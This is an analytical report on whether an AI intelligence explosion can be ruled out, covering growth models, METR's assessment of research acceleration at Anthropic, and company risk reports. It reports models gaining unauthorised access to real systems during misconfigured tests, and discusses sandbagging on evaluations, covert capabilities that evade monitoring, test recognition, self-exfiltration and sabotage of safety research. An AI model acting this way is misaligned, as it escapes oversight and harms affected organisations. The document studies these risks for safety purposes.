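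For AI, let *A* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work a system gets out of each unit of computing power. If AI can do research as well as people can, the labour available is *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to research. Twice the efficiency then provides twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

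With computing power fixed, *A* therefore grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β). The critical point is an exponent of one, where λ equals β. Above it, extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next one. (The ratio λ/β is the feedback gain of this loop.)

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so the exponent is 1.2. If *A* starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate of 100% a year, the solution is

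*A* = 1/(1 − 0.2*t*)⁵

which becomes infinite after five years. If λ is 0.5 and β is still 0.6, the exponent is 0.9 and the solution is (1 + 0.1*t*)¹⁰. Efficiency then grows without limit but more slowly than an exponential, and it never becomes infinite.

| Years | Efficiency if the exponent is 0.9 | If it is 1 (exponential growth) | If it is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 13 |
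| 4 | 29 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | no limit |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart with a noisy benchmark after one year, but after four years one is more than a hundred times ahead of another.

Papers on this subject use *r* for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, which is 1.2 in the first case. Others use it for the ratio λ/β, which crosses one at the same point as the exponent but is 1.33 in the first case. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses *r* for the rate at which capital is reinvested and *p* for its exponent.

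The model covers only part of what Good had in mind, because the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Looking for conditions that exclude it

Jafari and colleagues wanted conditions that a data centre's operators could check using records they already keep, such as electricity use, bandwidth and benchmark scores. They define a singularity as capability, or its rate of growth, becoming infinite in finite time. If capability *I* always grows at least as fast as *aI*^*p*, with *p* above one, this happens no later than

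*I*₀^(1−*p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1))

where *I*₀ is the starting capability. For the first case above, the formula gives five years. If *p* is at most one and *a* stays bounded, capability can't become infinite in finite time. The operators would estimate *p* by checking how much faster capability grows each time it rises by 1%.

Jafari and colleagues found that a limited electricity supply rules out a singularity only under a further assumption. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit of information, so a cap on power limits how much information a site can process per second. But the site's progress also depends on how much improvement a system gets out of each bit, and a more capable system may get more. In their model, caps on power and bandwidth exclude a singularity only if the improvement per bit grows no more than about proportionally with capability. Ruling out a singularity this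 way would require showing that this limit holds for systems far more capable than any that exist.

Jafari and colleagues propose one statistical test that is too weak to rule out an intelligence explosion. The analyst assumes that *p* is at most one and gives up the assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. Suppose the estimate is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% lower limit is about 0.77, so the analyst keeps the assumption, even though the best estimate is on the dangerous side of one. Noisier data make this test easier to pass. Ruling out an explosion requires the *upper* limit, here about 1.43, to be below one. Jafari and colleagues also propose this stricter condition, and a safety office should use it.

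The choice of scale can also mislead. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings. Because a rating is a logarithm of playing strength, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. In the first case above, an analyst who recorded the natural logarithm of efficiency would measure an exponent below one until efficiency had grown 148-fold, which takes more than three of the five years. She might conclude that the process was safe when it was already well on its way to infinity. This example suggests that the estimates by Jafari and colleagues depend on how the benchmark scores are scaled, although they think otherwise.

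They also propose enforcing a limit instead of discovering one. Operators could cap power, slow computing jobs or stop development at set points until a system passes an evaluation. If those controls kept growth below a suitable limit, the mathematics would rule out a singularity. The safety argument would then depend on whether operators complied and whether anyone else could continue the research without the controls.

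### Fast growth that never becomes infinite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A model with a singularity must stop matching reality before the singularity, just as an exponential model of population growth eventually does. He still asks what a singularity would require in theory, and finds that the standard equation makes one look easier to reach than it is.

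One reason is that the equation allows only powers of *A*. If *A* instead grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, it eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore need not end in a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow ever faster but never become infinite.

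Ord's more important reason is that improvement comes in steps. A company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If the pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

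If instead no generation can take less than a week, at most about 520 generations fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, however large the steps become. The same holds for any fixed minimum generation time. Ord proves that in a model with separate steps, a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

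He thinks this is very unlikely. Some loops are fast. For example, an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But each fast loop covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

This is a good exclusion argument because it requires only that generations have some minimum length, not that anyone measure it accurately. But it rules out very little of what people fear. If every generation took one month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 4,096-fold in a year without a singularity. Even an exponent below one offers limited reassurance. The case with an exponent of 0.9 assumed fixed computing power, but if computing power grew at a steady percentage rate, efficiency in the same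 model would eventually grow at five times that rate.

Ord stresses that faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stays the same. If AI made research ten times faster, companies would make a decade of progress every year. Safety research, company deliberations and governments might not speed up as much. Each new system could be a larger jump from the last, leaving society fewer chances to learn from moderately powerful ones. A system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt its successors. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability.

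He suggests that progress in an intelligence explosion might start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle into much faster exponential growth and finally level off. It could level off far below the limits of intelligence if the available training data or the design of neural networks held it back.

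Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, local measurements can neither rule out an intelligence explosion nor confirm that one is under way. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole relationship between capability and its rate of growth, including at levels nobody has reached. The exponent could rise from 0.9 today to 1.2 if better systems find ways to divide up research without duplicating work, or fall from 1.2 to 0.9 as the easy improvements run out. He still counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against it.

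### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that there was never good reason to expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but disputes that such rapid growth would follow.

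The growth in intelligence would have to continue for a long time, and rapid growth often doesn't. In 1960 a well-known model of the world's population, fitted to its accelerating growth, implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad raises the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a slightly better designer can build a much better machine. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows, at most, high returns at one moment, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

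He also expects growth to slow for more specific reasons. Ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Transistors are also nearing physical limits, with the smallest only about ten times as wide as an atom. And exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic.

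His evidence on ideas also counts less against an intelligence explosion than it first appears to. He cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so companies needed about eighteen times as much research to keep up the pace. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times, which puts λ/β at about five in Jones's model. If chips had supplied their own researchers in proportion to the number of transistors, the loop would have been far above its critical point, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

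Transistors do not do research, and the chip industry also needed increasingly expensive factories, so the calculation shows only that diminishing returns are compatible with runaway growth. To rule out an explosion on these grounds, one would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of useful labour grows.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. He writes that it is not enough for such growth to "fail to be ruled out by our evidence", and he thinks people should give it a low probability until its advocates have much stronger arguments. That is reasonable advice for a forecaster, but it does not rule out an explosion, and Thorstad does not claim that rapid growth is physically impossible. A regulator deciding whether a company may automate its research might put the burden on the company instead. If the company then argued that growth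 is safe because returns are low today, Thorstad's objection to extrapolating from one moment would count against that argument.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply by another philosopher, accepts part of his case. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce rapid changes that matter for safety.

### Can computing power hold research back?

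One of Thorstad's objections, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the self-improvement loop, has become the centre of the debate. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers can't run a thousand times as many experiments as a thousand people with the same chips. Suppose labour and computing power are equally important, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing power fixed, doubling labour raises research effort by only 41%, and λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The exponent in the first case drops from 1.2 to 0.8, which takes the loop from above its critical point to below it.

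One reply is that more efficient software also lets experiments run on less compute. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time efficiency doubles, both inputs grow together and the exponent goes back to 1.2. AI researchers may also choose better experiments. But some improvements may work only at a large scale, so researchers can't find or test them on small models, and running more small experiments would not help much.

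The economists' models are compatible with both positions because they differ on how easily labour can replace computing power. Under the square-root rule, more labour always helps, although it takes a hundred times as much to make research ten times faster. If each experiment instead needs a fixed minimum of computing power, extra labour eventually makes no difference. This hard limit on the pace of research would rule out a singularity, but it would rule out a dangerous acceleration only if it were low. A limit of five times today's pace would still allow five years' progress in one.

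### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Until 2026, outsiders had little evidence on this question from inside a leading AI company. In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. Anthropic later let METR look for such an acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis but no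 payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

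The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Many of the tasks also had clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

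METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also withheld METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, which would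 have been especially useful for ruling out an intelligence explosion.

The public evidence alone is more ambiguous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz thinks scores for unreleased models made that reading untenable. The result did not surprise him, but it did surprise others, such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

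### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in how much work researchers get done. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

Cotra starts with a doubling in the pace of progress and works out how much labour it would require. AI models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Because the measurements are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to finding better algorithms. Under the square-root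 rule, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times.

Ideas also become harder to find sooner when research speeds up. After several months, maintaining the faster pace takes more labour, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, meaning that each researcher does in one day what would otherwise take them ten. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

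Her estimate is close to the figure some Anthropic employees give informally, about twelve times. Other evidence suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold multiplication of labour very unlikely at that time. The models improved between April and October, but unless they improved a great deal, one of these estimates is wrong.

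Cotra's figure also depends on the square-root rule. If labour counted for only a third of what it takes to find better algorithms, it would have to rise by a factor of eight to 27 (two cubed to three cubed). Someone who thinks computing power is a severe bottleneck therefore has to explain how progress doubled anyway. They could accept an even larger effect on labour, or doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

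Cotra reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. She writes that if the effect on labour keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the compounding may not continue. In the simple feedback loop, a gain of 0.5 makes the total change level off at twice the initial one. A doubled pace could therefore be roughly where such a loop ends up, or an early stage of a runaway process.

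In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the conclusion that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. He finds only moderate support for the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence, even if computing power stays fixed.

He divides the loop into three stages. In the first, more capable models provide more research labour. He now considers this stage much stronger, because METR's findings suggest that a year's improvement in the models added far more labour than he had expected.

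The extra labour then has to increase total research effort, and the evidence for this step is weaker. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But Davidson found it more plausible that computing power limits research to several times today's pace. A twofold acceleration doesn't test that view because it is below the proposed limit. It also doesn't show whether researchers could keep finding better algorithms if they could no longer train ever larger models.

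Finally, the research effort has to produce better models. Davidson considers this stage slightly stronger too, because part of the earlier acceleration apparently came from progress getting easier. He adds that doubting AI's role does not undermine the whole result. If AI supplied little of the extra labour, then either research has become more productive, which also strengthens the loop, or some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, must have grown much faster.

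Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way", which fits the evidence better than either the extrapolation or a confident denial. A measured doubling is strong evidence that the loop exists and is no longer weak, but it is only one measurement, and whether an explosion follows depends on how the pace changes from one improvement to the next. With an exponent of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, and with an exponent of 0.9 it takes 7% more. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they are much too imprecise to detect a difference of that size.

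### What would count for and against exclusion

More precise measurements would help, particularly if they separated the effects of labour from those of computing power. The table lists observations that would affect whether anyone could rule out a dangerous acceleration.

| What to observe | Result that would support exclusion | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of software efficiency, with computing power fixed | Doublings get clearly longer over several generations of models | Doublings keep getting shorter |
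| Progress when a company adds AI labour but no computing power | It stops rising at a small multiple of today's pace | It keeps rising as labour increases |
| Time to design, train and test a new model | It stays at several months however much AI helps | It falls to weeks or days |
| Improvement from each generation | It stays below a limit whose cause researchers understand | It grows from one generation to the next |
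| Supply of computing power | AI does little to speed up the building of chips and data centres | AI speeds it up substantially |

An argument that rules out an intelligence explosion does not need every row of the table. If each new generation takes at least three months and at most doubles efficiency, then four generations in a year can raise efficiency at most sixteenfold. That limit holds regardless of how AI affects labour. Someone still has to decide whether a sixteenfold improvement in a year would be safe, and a company could also raise capability by buying more chips.

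One result in the right-hand column would defeat an argument that relied on that row, but it would not show that an explosion was coming. Doublings might get shorter for two years because AI was taking over people's tasks, but that source of acceleration would be gone once AI had taken over all of them.

Results in the middle column are harder to rely on because they have to remain true for systems that nobody has built. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could use the size of the nitrogen nucleus as a pessimistic figure, but no comparable figure exists for how much a more capable system could improve research. Until researchers find one, results in the first three rows can show that an explosion has become less likely, but only a limit with a known cause can rule it out.

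Companies could collect much of this evidence now. They could give some research teams far more AI labour without giving them more computing power, and compare their progress with that of other teams. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Outside evaluators would also need permission to publish enough of their findings for others to check them. METR did not have that permission for its analysis of bottlenecks.

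## How AI developers have tried to rule out dangerous capabilities

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can measure a trend over several generations of models, so they have tried to show that each new model lacks particular dangerous abilities. This worked while models were weak. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of its tests of automated research, and the company had come to rely on staff surveys and overall judgements of risk.

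### Tests that any dangerous model could pass

A rule-out evaluation is a test meant to show that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, so that its developer does not yet need stricter safeguards. Evaluators can't safely ask a model to help build a real weapon, and finding out whether it could run a research programme alone would take months, so they choose easier tasks that any dangerous model could do. A model that can't answer textbook questions about laboratory methods, or finish a few hours of routine programming, presumably can't do anything harder in the same field.

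Success reveals much less, since most people who can boil an egg can't run a kitchen either. Suppose evaluators start by giving a new model a 5% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their test 99% of the time, and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.06%

The 5% is a guess, but if the model fails the test, the odds that it has the dangerous capability drop by a factor of 90, whatever figure the evaluators start from. If the model passes, the chance rises from 5% to about 34%, which calls for a closer look, though the model still probably lacks the capability.

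Now suppose that harmless models improve until 95% of them pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 5.2%. Evaluators call such a test saturated. The test no longer rules out danger, and a pass is hardly evidence of danger either.

The 99% figure also needs justification. A capable model can fail a test because the evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions, or because it deliberately held back. If one dangerous model in five would fail for such reasons, the risk after a failed test is about 1.2%, twenty times higher than under the 99% assumption.

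Companies can write harder tests, but some dangerous models might fail them. A model could do very badly at one difficult procedure and still help someone past the step where they were stuck. Uplift trials measure this help more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes two such trials in biology. Uplift trials are slower than automated tests, and researchers still have to judge how success in a trial relates to success in making a weapon.

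### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched levels of safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but it could no longer clearly do so for Claude Opus 4. It therefore released that model in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards meant for models above the threshold, although it had not determined that the model had crossed it.

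OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards meant for systems that could.

Both companies considered being unable to rule out a danger reason enough to take precautions. The consequences of a false alarm were also tolerable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the stricter safeguards, which include real-time conversation filters, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, vetting of users who need an exemption, and protection against theft of the model. These safeguards cost money and inconvenience some legitimate users, but Anthropic could still sell the model. It kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level of safeguards.

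Taking precautions is a much greater burden for a developer if nobody has yet built the next level of safeguards, or if the only precaution left is to stop. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work needed for research in important fields. The company used AI research, which its staff understood best, as an early proxy for the other fields. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of the tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

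METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

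At first, five of the sixteen chose something higher, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. The company reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But the method was biased, because Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a "no".

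The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that their answers were a main input into whether Anthropic would rule out the threshold, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial it had run in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

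METR graded the report's main claims separately on reasoning, information provided and whether it agreed. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found significant problems in the reasoning for both. It was unsure whether the inability to fully automate research was enough to establish a low risk, because progress might still speed up enormously if people chose the direction of research and AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR also thought AI research was probably a good proxy for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before other fields.

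METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had a clean record in public use. That evidence was not available on the day of release, and it will never exist for a model that a company never releases. METR sent Anthropic its review on 27 April, nearly three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover.

### From thresholds to overall judgements

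Anthropic published the February report under the third version of its policy. In the earlier versions, it judged whether a model was above or below a capability threshold. Under the new one, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it judges the overall risk from all its models, including those it uses only internally. It had practised writing such a report in October 2025, with the pilot by Bowman and colleagues.

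An overall assessment can take account of safeguards as well as abilities. A model that knows a lot about biology may still pose little risk if reliable filters stop people from misusing it, but a capability test would show only that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also reports both marginal risk, which is what its models add to the danger from other companies' models, and absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company that reported only marginal risk could call itself safe because its competitors were equally dangerous.

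However, readers have less to check. The February summary rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It doesn't give probabilities for these ratings, so an outsider can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business at the frontier lets it do other beneficial things. Weighing benefits this way is legitimate, and the break-even probability depends on it, but Anthropic wants to proceed and is estimating the benefits of its own existence.

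The new policy also weakened the link between evidence and action. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year.

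In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who would use it to defend important systems, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company notes that its policy did not require this restriction, so following its thresholds alone might have led to a general release. For the first time, it also held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely.

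### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's confidence fell over the next few months, as its ratings for two of the risks show.

| Risk | February 2026 | April 2026, for Mythos Preview | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Threshold not crossed, but less confidence than for any earlier model | Low; threshold not met, but less confidence than before |

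A model is misaligned if it acts on aims or reasoning that a well-informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased system that its staff used heavily for programming and for generating training data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, says the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months.

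The threshold for automated research was now a doubling of the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic had described it as compressing two years of progress into one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the August wording, which compares the pace with "pre-AI-acceleration rates". The fixed baseline matters because smaller yearly increases add up. If the pace rose by 40% a year, no year would be twice as fast as the one before, but after two years the pace would be 1.96 times the starting pace.

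Even with a fixed baseline, someone has to decide what caused an acceleration. Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessors than the earlier trend had predicted, but Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI's help with research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The evidence on Model 2 was also mixed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of the earlier Mythos 5 on a combined index of benchmarks, but scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

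The case about misalignment was more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August builds it from eight claims. They cover misalignment that the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is a product:

risk = (chance that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

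Mowshowitz accepts the formula but points out that it is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the values. The factors also affect each other. Anthropic thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. Mowshowitz disagreed, because safeguards would probably miss misalignment that testing and monitoring had already failed to detect.

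Many of Anthropic's arguments depend on its claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason or act without leaving signs that its monitoring would detect. If that claim is wrong, the absence of alarming behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence, and several of the other arguments fail too. Anthropic acknowledged this dependence and listed hidden capabilities first among its limitations. It also listed the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believed, which had been the main disagreement in METR's (2026) review of its earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

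Another claim was that the company had considered enough possible routes to disaster. It examined eight, including a model that secretly weakens safety research and one that copies itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz thought the list useful but insufficient. A company's success with eight dangers it thought of and prepared for is poor evidence that it is ready for one it hasn't thought of. The evidence would be better if other people had chosen the eight after the safeguards were in place.

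The claims, taken at face value, implied that the risk from naturally arising misalignment was very low. Anthropic rated the risk low rather than very low because it had become less certain of the claims. Ord and colleagues recommend this adjustment for any argument that might contain a flaw.

### Looking and finding nothing

SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to recent security incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error in the tests left the models connected to the open internet.

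Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models had written and done. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, including one that contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

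The second search was far better than the first, but it does not show that there were only four serious cases. If a search finds each serious case with probability *x*, it finds all four with probability *x*⁴, which is 5% when *x* is about 0.47. Finding all four known cases therefore shows, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the search finds at least about half of such cases. That bound also assumes that any undiscovered cases would be as easy to find as the known ones. All four came from tests by the same partner, and a model that broke rules in another setting might leave different traces.

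The incidents are weak evidence that the models had dangerous goals, since the models had been instructed to attack systems they were told weren't real. They are better evidence that oversight can miss such cases, since before the first search Anthropic could truthfully have reported that it knew of none.

### What METR accepted and what it could not exclude

METR published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate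 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Like a rule-out evaluation, an argument from limited abilities stops holding as models improve. If confidence had rested mainly on the safeguards, the conclusion might have held for the next model too. METR's agreement in October therefore provides little reassurance about Model 2's successors.

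In November METR reviewed the section on automated research with far more access, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold of doubled progress. Its separate measurement of research speed at Anthropic, published the same day, had an uncertainty range that included values above and below a factor of two.

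A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low, but the warning is useful only if it arrives in time. Anthropic judged in August that its July models were below the threshold, and outsiders first learned in November that this might be wrong. METR had suggested in the spring that Anthropic also track leading indicators, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different parts of research.

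Anthropic also changed how it handled doubt. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards because it could not show that Opus 4 was below a threshold. In August 2026 it said its best judgement was that its models were below another threshold, but that it was less sure than before. Under the 2025 approach, growing doubt would have been a reason to treat the threshold as crossed.

The table compares what METR accepted in each review of a Risk Report with what it thought the evidence had failed to exclude.

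| Review | Conclusion METR accepted | What remained possible on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low | On the survey alone, up to a 50% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher |
| Misalignment, August report | Catastrophic risk was probably low | Serious misalignment that Anthropic's methods would not have detected |
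| Automated research, August report | Catastrophic risk from the July models was low | Progress had already doubled |

METR agreed with Anthropic in all three cases and found the evidence inadequate in at least the first two. In agreeing, METR was making a forecast, which is what an investor or minister needs to know how worried to be about today's models. In calling the evidence inadequate, it was judging whether Anthropic had met a standard of exclusion, which matters more to someone deciding whether Anthropic's methods could justify a more capable model.

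### Overall judgement or fixed thresholds

The best argument for overall judgement is that people write thresholds before they know what they will be measuring. Anthropic first worried about a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, but METR pointed out that progress could accelerate dramatically before AI could do the whole job. The tests stopped working within a few years. A fixed threshold would also have missed Mythos Preview, whose most worrying ability was in cybersecurity, an area outside the four main risks in Anthropic's reports. And if a model crosses a threshold in an obviously harmless way, enforcing the rule wastes effort and may make people resent it.

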